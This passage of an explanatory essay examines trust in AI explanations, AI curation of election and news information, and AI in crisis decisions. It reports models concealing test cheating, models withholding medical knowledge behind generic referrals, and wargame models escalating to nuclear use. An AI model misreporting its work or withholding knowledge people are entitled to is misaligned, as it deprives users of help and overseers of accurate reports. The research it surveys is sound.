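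In another study that year, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such after-the-fact justification was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did badly on the other study's test, so a single "faithfulness score" would mean little.

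Models can also misreport what they did, like those in the UK's cyber tests that would not admit to cheating. The refusals in IatroBench have a similar fault, because a patient who gets a generic referral can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The model's answer to the psychiatrist suggests that it was withholding the knowledge.

Marchal and colleagues hope researchers will one day trace a model's real reasoning through its internal workings, but they admit the methods may not scale to the largest models. Until then, people should use a written explanation as a list of things to check. If a forecast cites three gauges, an engineer can read them. Lumbroso's test is useful here because it checks only whether the stated reason predicts what the system does next, which doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model.

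### Whether human experts could meet these demands

Few human experts would pass all these tests. Patients can't inspect a surgeon's reasoning, and most of Hardwig's 99 physicists couldn't have defended every number in their own paper. People are also often wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Demanding perfectly faithful explanations from AI would therefore set a standard that no doctor or judge could meet.

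People trust a surgeon partly because she has a licence to lose, colleagues who can question her, and years of supervised work behind her. Marchal and colleagues likewise argue that experts' credibility rests partly on peer review and penalties for dishonesty. AI systems have few such supports so far, and their errors can reach far more people. It is reasonable to hold an AI system's outputs to a higher standard while the institutions around it are weak, and to relax that standard as they improve.

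The objection does show that not every user needs access to the grounds. The shopkeeper would gain little from a table of gauge readings. It is enough that an independent hydrologist can inspect and challenge the readings, and that the shopkeeper has good reason to believe somebody has done so. But humility has to be visible to the shopkeeper herself, because no hydrologist will be with her when she reads the warning at two in the morning. If the upper gauge has failed and the forecast is partly a guess, the message on her phone has to include that information.

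## Information curation: letting AI select what people know

The shopkeeper can question what the warning on her phone says, but not what it leaves out. Anyone who learns about the world from AI answers has the same problem, and more people do so every year. In a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries, 38 percent of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 percent in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026). Ten percent of people, and 16 percent of those under 35, now use chatbots for news (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026).

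Only 12 percent of people in the nine-country survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. But a chatbot that summarizes human reporting also determines much of what its users learn, even if a journalist reported every fact in the answer.

### Where faults enter and who could notice them

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot how to vote by post. The system retrieves pages that look relevant, ranks them, summarises those at the top, leaves out the rest and may adapt the answer to data it has about the voter.

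If the system fails to retrieve the county's election page, its answer may leave out the right deadline. The county clerk could notice this, but the voter probably couldn't. Sometimes sources are missing for legal reasons. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a British think tank's analysis that found no BBC material in ChatGPT's answers about UK news, because of licensing agreements. A reader who sees several reputable links has no reason to suspect that the national broadcaster is missing.

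Ranking can change how people feel as well as what they read. During the 2024 US election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts hostile to political opponents in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. For ten days they moved those posts up for some people and down for others, which shifted feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Users see only one order of posts, so detecting the effect takes an experiment like this.

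An AI summary can describe a proposed law as already passed. Anyone who opens the source can catch that mistake, but *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Personalisation makes faults harder to find because there is no longer one answer to check. Marchal and colleagues worry that a personalised agent might withhold some information it classes as too complex or distressing for a user. Two neighbours could get different answers to the same question and find out only by comparing them. Outside testers may also miss the difference, since they usually use accounts with no history.

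### Measuring what is missing

People can spot an omission only if they know what a complete answer would contain. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Fifteen of the questions for each state were ones an ordinary voter might ask. To check for omissions in the answers to these, the researchers had first used official sources to list every deadline, exception and pending change a voter would need to know.

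In English, 71 percent of the answers to voters' questions were accurate and complete, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. Another 16 percent were correct but left out something important, so a voter who followed them could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. If a careful voter checked every sentence and threw out the outdated and wrong answers, 16 in 87 of the remaining answers, or about 18 percent, would still be incomplete.

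OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61 percent of the time. If faults are independent, a voter who asks five questions has a 56 percent chance of getting accurate and complete answers to all of them from GPT-5.5 and about an 8 percent chance from Muse Spark. In Spanish, the average for all six chatbots fell from 71 to 55 percent, mostly because more answers were incomplete.

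De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between what a chatbot cited and how accurate it was, so links were a poor guide to quality. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections and found that chatbots pointed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time. A link to that site would at least let voters look for what the answer omits.

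De la Fuente and colleagues picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so chatbots may do better elsewhere. They also asked each question only once and accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the consumer products' safeguards.

### How often the answers are wrong

A test just before the US midterm elections in November 2026 found a similar error rate. The consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained an error that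 could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR also asked five chatbots to recommend candidates to three invented New York voters. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates, but none gave the independent voter one.

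Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the logistics test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had found Claude's answers there similar to those on the website. Anthropic also said that about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude in one September week included requests for voting recommendations. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair criticism of NPR's candidate test, but not of the logistics test, which used ordinary questions. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

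Before the election, Anthropic reported that two of its models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of its test questions about the midterms. It concluded that users consistently get up-to-date information. Searching is necessary for that, but it doesn't guarantee that the system finds the right page.

Suzgun and colleagues showed this in a recent international audit of AI answers about news. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Four of the chatbots were right more than 90 percent of the time. Of the errors, 71.5 percent arose because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. For example, one BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English sources that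 put the share at 10 to 12 percent. Accuracy in Hindi was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages.

These scores are higher than the chatbots would get in ordinary use, because real users don't supply five possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day check, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent. The BBC is also easier to find online than most local newspapers.

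The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had earlier run a broader audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of four chatbots and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sources were missing, wrong or didn't support the claim in 31 percent of answers, 20 percent had inaccuracies and 14 percent lacked context. One answer to a serious question about Elon Musk presented a satirical radio sketch as fact.

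Suzgun and colleagues asked for single facts, whereas the EBU's journalists also judged sourcing and context, so the difference between the two audits does not show a leap in quality. The BBC's own results allow a better comparison over time, with the share of answers that had significant problems falling from 51 to 37 percent between two rounds in 2025. The standards used to judge answers matter as much as the models. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error, about three times the rate that de la Fuente and colleagues found.

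Developers have since released stronger models than most of those tested. Stronger models may choose better search terms and sources, but they can't retrieve a page that no search engine has indexed or that a publisher has blocked.

Chatbots also vary in how they handle a false assumption in a question. De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on famous election myths, and no model endorsed the myth more than 4 percent of the time. Suzgun and colleagues asked about real news events with small details changed, as a user who misremembered them might. Models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on the correct versions scored between 19 and 70 percent on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. Chatbots can find fact-checkers' published rebuttals of famous myths, but not of an individual user's mistake about recent news.

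### Persuasion with and without the truth

Chatbots can also change what people think about an issue. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Personalising the arguments mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

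Hause Lin and colleagues found that, before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. People in these experiments had agreed to a political conversation, so the effect on someone who only asks about a polling station is probably smaller.

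The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

In later experiments, released in 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory. Requiring accuracy therefore helps truth more than falsehood, though a curator can still mislead people by selecting only the true facts that favour one side.

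Chatbots can also help voters learn. Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared people who used BallotBot, a chatbot for questions about ballot measures, with people who had only the usual voter guide. BallotBot users did 18 percent better on in-depth questions and answered them 10 percent faster. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports another experiment, with 2,474 voters, in which users of a voter-information chatbot rated it trustworthy and felt more positive about supporters of the other party. Their ratings show that people will use such a tool, but don't show whether they would notice if it left something out.

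On X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and since July 2025 AI systems have been able to write them too. Whether a person or an AI wrote it, a note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so people with opposing views decide which AI notes the public sees. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts of a misleading post fell by about 46 percent once a note appeared, though many notes come too late to stop the initial spread. Their study covered notes written by people, not AI.

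### One superior intermediary or many rivals

Some people would go further and let AI decide what is misinformation. An AI system can check a million posts a day, which no newsroom can do, and compare 40 articles faster than any reader. It also has no career or party of its own, so supporters can hope it would judge more neutrally than any editor. It would still make mistakes, but they can argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. Marchal and colleagues see some of the same promise in agents that flag errors in political debate or help a patient spot a conflict of interest in a doctor's advice.

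The aggregate argument leaves much open. Suppose 2 percent of a million daily posts are seriously misleading. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will hide 18,000 misleading posts and 9,800 legitimate ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the 9,800 posts contained. If many of them were early reports of a dangerous medicine, hiding them could do enormous harm.

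The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* objects that developers may be unable to count the system's mistakes. To know that the flagged posts are misinformation, they must know that the process that selected them is reliable, which they can't know without already knowing that the posts it flags are misinformation. They can test a small sample of the decisions, but they depend on public argument to expose the other mistakes, and a system that hides posts may silence the people who would have pointed them out.

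Developers could break the circle by following expert consensus, but the paper argues that consensus is most secure on easy questions, such as whether the Sun is a star, and that political questions are mostly harder. Experts may agree for practical reasons while some keep their doubts, and their agreement can change. Misinformation can also contain true facts. For example, an accurate count of deaths reported after vaccination can leave readers with the false belief that vaccines caused all of them.

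The paper favours a decentralised system in which AI is one intermediary alongside many human ones, all passing expert knowledge on to citizens and challenging each other's versions. A doctor might correct a newspaper's account of a vaccine, and a journalist might find that the doctor overlooked a recent trial.

The circularity objection is strongest for questions that no independent source can settle. A county clerk can confirm a postal-vote deadline without knowing how a chatbot works, so outsiders can measure how often the chatbot gets deadlines wrong. They can't measure its errors this way when it describes whether a government has handled immigration fairly. AI could reasonably do more of the curating of facts that can be checked independently, while contested questions need several rival accounts.

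Human intermediaries have faults too. They copy each other, some have sponsors or party loyalties, and people can choose the ones who flatter them. Trust in news is at its lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. But replacing human intermediaries would also damage the AI systems, which need somebody to do the original reporting. The EBU notes that the number of readers reaching the *Financial Times* through search has fallen by 25 to 30 percent, and warns that AI answers may be diverting people from publishers. If a local newspaper closes for lack of readers, chatbots lose its future reporting as well.

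### Records of origin and protected knowledge

Marchal and colleagues propose two kinds of support for a shared body of knowledge. The technical kind would give each AI agent a secure digital identity showing who owns it and which model it runs on. Signed records would let people trace a piece of content back through every agent that changed it. If one agent picked up a fictional story about a company's collapse and others repeated it, an investigator could see that 50 reports had a single source.

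Such records go further than a watermark that shows only whether AI made an image, since a genuine photograph with the wrong caption can also mislead. However, Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that governments or companies could use the records for surveillance, so an activist might have good reason not to sign a video. The records also can't show that a claim is true, or that an agent ignored a better source.

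The other support is institutional. Marchal and colleagues want governments and private funders to invest in librarians, journalists, academics and others who produce and check knowledge. They also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain these as references for people and AI. A sanctuary would help most when synthetic text had made ordinary searches unreliable, but its curators would have to leave some material out. Marchal and colleagues therefore want communities to have a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge, and several sanctuaries would be safer than one.

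### What would make trust in a curator reasonable

A society has good grounds to let an AI system curate public information if readers can see its sources, outsiders test what it omits, independent curators can contradict it and people can get its mistakes corrected. The outside tests should cover every language the service offers and report omissions separately from false statements. They don't need to be huge. If 16 percent of 900 answers are incomplete, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, rising to about 6 for the 150 answers from a single chatbot. Testers also need accounts with realistic histories, or they will miss whatever personalisation removes.

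Several chatbots don't necessarily select information independently. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots cited noticeably different sources, yet in Hindi those from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions. A library that offers visitors three chatbots should therefore also keep a local newspaper and the clerk's phone number on the desk. The curators should also have different sources of funding, since advertising can give several companies the same reason to favour sponsors.

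A right of correction has to cover omissions. If a chatbot leaves a candidate off a list of people standing for office, the candidate needs a quick way to be added before the election. Marchal and colleagues propose a public log of false outputs that developers have withdrawn. Developers could do more than newspapers can, because they often keep conversation records. If a chatbot has given 3,000 people the wrong deadline, the company could send each of them the right one.

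### One confident answer in a crisis

CDAC Network's *The infrastructure of trust* explains, from the viewpoint of humanitarian work, why emergencies make all of this harder. A traditional search shows people several sources to compare, whereas a chatbot gives them one combined answer. In a crisis, reports often conflict, and a road that is safe in the morning may be dangerous by the afternoon. The combined answer may make the situation seem more certain than it is, even if it contains no invented facts.

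The EBU's audit supports this worry. Excluding sourcing problems, its journalists found significant faults in 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Old information is one cause. If an open road has a 10 percent chance of closing in any hour, a three-hour-old report that it is open has a 27 percent chance of being wrong, since 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.27. A driver who sees the time of the report can allow for this, but a chatbot that omits the time makes an old report seem as reliable as a new one.

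AI can also lack local knowledge. CDAC Network points out that a phrase which looks harmless in translation may carry an ethnic or political threat, and that a dashboard can show a surge of rumours without showing whether people are afraid, joking or being manipulated. It wants people to know when AI was involved in what they are told, to be able to correct it, and to be able to refuse the system without losing access to aid. A family that doesn't trust a chatbot should still be able to register for food with a person.

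People in danger shouldn't have to compare five conflicting reports. They need a short message, but it can still include the time and source of the information. "Valley road open at 06:10, says the highways desk; call if you find it blocked" takes a few seconds longer to read than "Valley road is open", but someone who reads it at noon will know to check again before driving.

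## Crisis response: letting AI judge under time pressure

A driver who doubts a message about the valley road can call the highways desk, but the official deciding whether to close it may have ten minutes, two conflicting reports and no one left to ask.

A crisis decision has four steps: detecting a threat, assessing it, choosing a response and acting. AI is much better at some of these steps than at others, so a public body has to decide separately whether to trust it with each one.

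### What AI does at each step

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, finds that AI is strongest at detection. Machine learning can process satellite images, sensor readings and weather data faster than any team of people. It works best on hazards that recur often in similar conditions. If the climate or landscape has changed since a model was trained, its predictions are less accurate and may also be overconfident. SAPEA therefore sees value in combining AI with traditional forecasting models, which often work better for events unlike past ones.

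AI can also speed up assessment, for example by mapping damaged buildings from drone pictures. But a satellite image that shows how far a flood has spread doesn't show how many people are trapped without safe drinking water. The same data can also support opposite conclusions. SAPEA describes a comparison that ranked communes in Burkina Faso by how vulnerable their people were, once with an index based on theory and once with a statistical method that finds patterns in the data. Many of the most vulnerable communes in one ranking were among the least vulnerable in the other. There is no ground truth for vulnerability, so a relief agency can't use a track record to choose between the rankings.

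Software can work out where to put field hospitals or how to share out ambulances, but SAPEA advises against giving AI any choice that trades one group's interests against another's. It also warns that language models trained on human feedback give a narrow range of answers, whereas crisis planners need to consider unlikely disasters. SAPEA noted that research on language models in crises was still sparse, and its review dates from December 2025, so its assessment of their errors predates the models now in use.

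For the last step, SAPEA distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must approve each action, from one "on the loop", who supervises and can override. Giving the machine more autonomy can make the human-machine team perform worse, because people lose track of the situation. SAPEA found no evidence on how much human control each crisis task needs.

### What pressure takes away

Ordinary decisions have protections that people hardly notice. A colleague reads the draft, new data arrive, and someone can still cancel the order. Suppose 5 percent of an AI system's orders are wrong, and each of these three protections stops half of the errors that reach it. About 0.6 percent of orders then do harm, since 0.05 × 0.5<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.006. In an emergency that leaves no time for any of the protections, all of the wrong orders do harm, which is eight times as many, even though the system is just as accurate.

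### Hurricanes and constant checking

AI's best record in crisis work is in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast for each storm every six hours, and after the season it compares the forecasts with what the storms did. In 2025 its forecasters used AI weather models in live operations for the first time. According to the National Weather Service, the center and its partners tested and verified the tools before relying on them.

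Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average distance in nautical miles between where each source predicted a storm would be and where it was in 2025:

| | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
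| NHC forecasters | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| GFS, the main US physics-based model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the center also measures skill against a simple baseline that knows only how the storm has been moving and how past storms behaved:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{e_{\text{baseline}}-e_{\text{forecast}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

For forecasts three days ahead in the Atlantic, the baseline missed by 293.5 nautical miles. DeepMind's error was 77 percent smaller than that, the forecasters' was 72 percent smaller and the GFS's was 56 percent smaller. The forecasters could usually see DeepMind's prediction before they issued their own, and copying it would have made their three-day forecasts more accurate on average.

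They had a reason not to. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, explains that computer models can swing from one run to the next, while the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Steadiness matters because a county can't keep starting and canceling an evacuation each time the forecast changes.

The forecasters also did better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. That comparison covers 2023 to 2025, so it mostly tests models older than DeepMind's. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model and the forecasters predicted intensity in general about equally well.

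DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. By 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30 percent more accurate than the center's across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Lowry. Before Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle in October, conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the right stretch of coast from the start (Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, for NPR). Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted landfall to within a few hours, while the conventional systems predicted it at least a day too late (Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). A town that relied on the later time would have lost a day of its evacuation.

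That analysis is preliminary, and it comes from a company whose founder used to lead the center's work on AI. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the new evidence comes from the Pacific. Even so, two seasons of forecasts checked against real storms are better grounds for trust than exist for any other crisis system.

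The trust doesn't extend to every AI weather model, or to everything one model predicts. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks very well, but it predicted intensity worse than a simple baseline built from past storms. An official who had learned to trust its track forecasts might also have trusted its forecast of a weak storm and left people in their homes.

### Events too rare to learn from

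A hurricane model can learn about extreme storms only if its training data includes some. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained an AI weather model after removing every strong hurricane from its data. The model then forecast the strongest hurricanes as weaker storms. When they removed strong hurricanes from only one ocean, the model could still predict them there, because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

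Wars, reactor accidents and dam failures offer few similar cases to learn from, and by the rule of three a perfect record over so few would prove little. It is also hard to tell whether a decision was right. If a town evacuates and the dam holds, that doesn't show that staying was an acceptable risk, because the dam might still have had a 30 percent chance of failing. A dam operator can't check such odds over many similar days, as a weather forecaster can.

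### The Chinese ship

An incident during the US war with Iran in the spring of 2026 shows how an error in assessment can reach the people who act on it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

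Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war".

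The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also uncertain whether war would have followed.

If the account is right, people were in the loop throughout. An analyst asked the question, officers read the report and commanders planned the boarding. But the second use of AI had removed the signs that might have made them suspicious. A report in the usual format looks as though somebody has already checked it, so it invites fewer questions than a rough chatbot answer. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, who points out that there were bad intelligence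 officers before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

A simple precaution would have been to mark which statements in the report came from a chatbot and link each to its source. According to CNN, the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Citing a government audit, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A month earlier, the defense secretary had announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force.

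### The school in Minab

On the first day of the same war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause. The US military was using Maven, a command system made by Palantir that helps staff find and select targets, but its role in this strike is still disputed. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

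The dispute matters for blame, but a stale record could have misled a person as easily as a machine. AI may have contributed less directly, by increasing the pace of the strikes. Keating cites Bloomberg's reporting that Maven enabled 1,000 strikes that day, or one every 86 seconds on average. If a reviewer needed half an hour to check each target against recent pictures, the checks would take 500 hours, and finishing them within a day would require more than 20 people working around the clock.

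Planners can do such checks in advance, but the data then have time to go out of date. If 2 percent of the buildings on a list change their use each year, about 18 percent of the entries are wrong after ten years. A human approver who sees only the old entry will approve it. The approver needs to see the date of the last check, and the system should not propose any target whose record is too old.

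### What Petrov had

People who want a human in the loop often have Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and the satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

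Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and ground radar showed nothing. He was also an engineer who knew that the warning system was new and had faults. Some arithmetic shows how much such knowledge matters. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Only about 1 alarm in 100 is then real. Suppose also that 1 percent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while 90 percent of false alarms would show so few. The chance that this alarm is real then drops to about 1 in 9,000.

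A person who sees only the word "launch" can't reason this way. To do what Petrov did, a human in the loop needs a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the machine, an idea of what the real event would look like, and knowledge of how the system tends to fail. They also need a few minutes to think and an employer who will accept a refusal. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly, which would do little to encourage other officers to question an alarm.

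His story is weaker evidence for human judgement in general. A better computer could have compared the satellite data with the radar and calculated the low odds itself. People also dismiss real alarms. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor and reported a large group of planes. The officer who took the call was expecting American bombers and told them not to worry.

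In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a sensible rule for choosing and acting. But the errors in Petrov's bunker and on the analyst's screen happened during detection and assessment, which the agreement doesn't cover. A leader with sole authority to launch can still base that decision on a false report.

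### Wargames with language models

Since nobody can test AI advisers in real nuclear crises, researchers use simulated ones. In an early, much-cited 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider, had a language model play all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 turns. Each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training explained its choice with the words "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are now obsolete.

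In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated the experiment with two simple changes that any user could make, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security work were premature. Their result can also support more caution, because if how readily a model escalates depends on a user's settings, somebody needs to control those settings.

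Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent wargame, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, and wrote out their reasoning before each move. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the games. Full-scale attacks on cities and strategic targets were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

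GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it faced a deadline. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them. When the game had a fixed end, it escalated sharply as the end approached and won three quarters of the time. An agency that had tested the model only without a deadline would have thought it safe for crises, even though crises usually have deadlines.

There are good reasons to doubt that the models would advise real governments in the same way. They may have recognised that they were in a game and played to win, and no real person could die. Their training data also contain many thrillers in which crises end in war. Under the rules, both sides had nuclear weapons and a series of increasingly severe steps for using them. There were only 21 games, and developers have since replaced all three models.

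Comparing language models with human players is fairer than comparing them with perfect restraint. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a simulated crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts and with language models. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly on particular actions. People in wargames aren't risking their lives, so such studies can't show whether people or models would do better in a real crisis. But they can reveal faults, such as behaviour that changes near a deadline, that an agency should look for before it uses a model as an adviser.

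### Advice in a medical emergency

Medical emergencies are far more common than nuclear ones, and many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they call a doctor. In a study published in February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. They wrote 60 cases from 21 fields of medicine and varied details such as the patient's sex and what relatives thought, which gave them 960 answers to grade.

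The service recommended something less urgent than going to an emergency department in 52 percent of the cases that physicians classed as emergencies. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. It did worse when the danger was less obvious, and told some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice if the patient mentioned that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor.

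OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people usually use the service. David Fraile Navarro and colleagues objected more specifically that the test forced the service to choose one of four lettered answers and kept it from asking questions. In their own smaller test of five other models, advice on an asthma emergency was right 80 percent of the time in a more natural conversation, compared with 48 percent under the exam-like rules. The 52 percent figure therefore probably overstates the error rate in everyday use, but an error rate of one in five would still be alarming in an asthma emergency.

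Natural conversation can also introduce errors. In an experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, also published in February 2026, 1,298 people in Britain read a description of an illness and decided what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The language models alone were right 56 percent of the time. People who consulted them were right no more than 44 percent of the time, and did no better than people who used their usual methods. Those who consulted a model often left out symptoms that mattered, or couldn't tell which of its suggestions to follow. A frightened person is unlikely to describe symptoms more completely than these volunteers did.

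Hospitals find out within hours whether a patient was having an emergency, so a chatbot's advice could in principle be checked as thoroughly as a hurricane model's forecasts. But the developer usually doesn't learn what happened to the user. Until health services and developers find a way to share outcomes that protects patients' privacy, chatbots should send people to emergency care when it's unclear whether they need it, even though this will add some unnecessary patients to waiting rooms.

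### Rules to set before the crisis

Most of the conditions that make it reasonable to delegate decisions to AI in a crisis have to be in place before the crisis starts. For example, a river authority could decide in spring, after a public hearing, that its AI system may order the evacuation of named streets once two separate gauges pass four metres. Then nobody has to argue during the flood about whether the system has that power or whether the power extends to the next district.

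Rehearsals show whether the rule works. Besides planting wrong orders, trainers should sometimes feed the system old gauge readings to see whether anyone notices. A drill may also reveal that the officer authorized to stop an order is on a different radio channel.

The permission should expire automatically, say after six hours, unless an official renews it. If staff have to withdraw it themselves, they may forget on a busy night and leave the system in charge after the emergency has passed. Because expiry could interrupt an evacuation, the system should warn the duty officer half an hour before, and orders it has already given should remain in force.

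The authority also has to be able to work without the system. Floods cut power and data lines, and a government can suspend a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June. Staff need paper maps, radios and a printed list of residents who can't leave without help. They should also run some drills with the system switched off so that they don't forget how to work without it.

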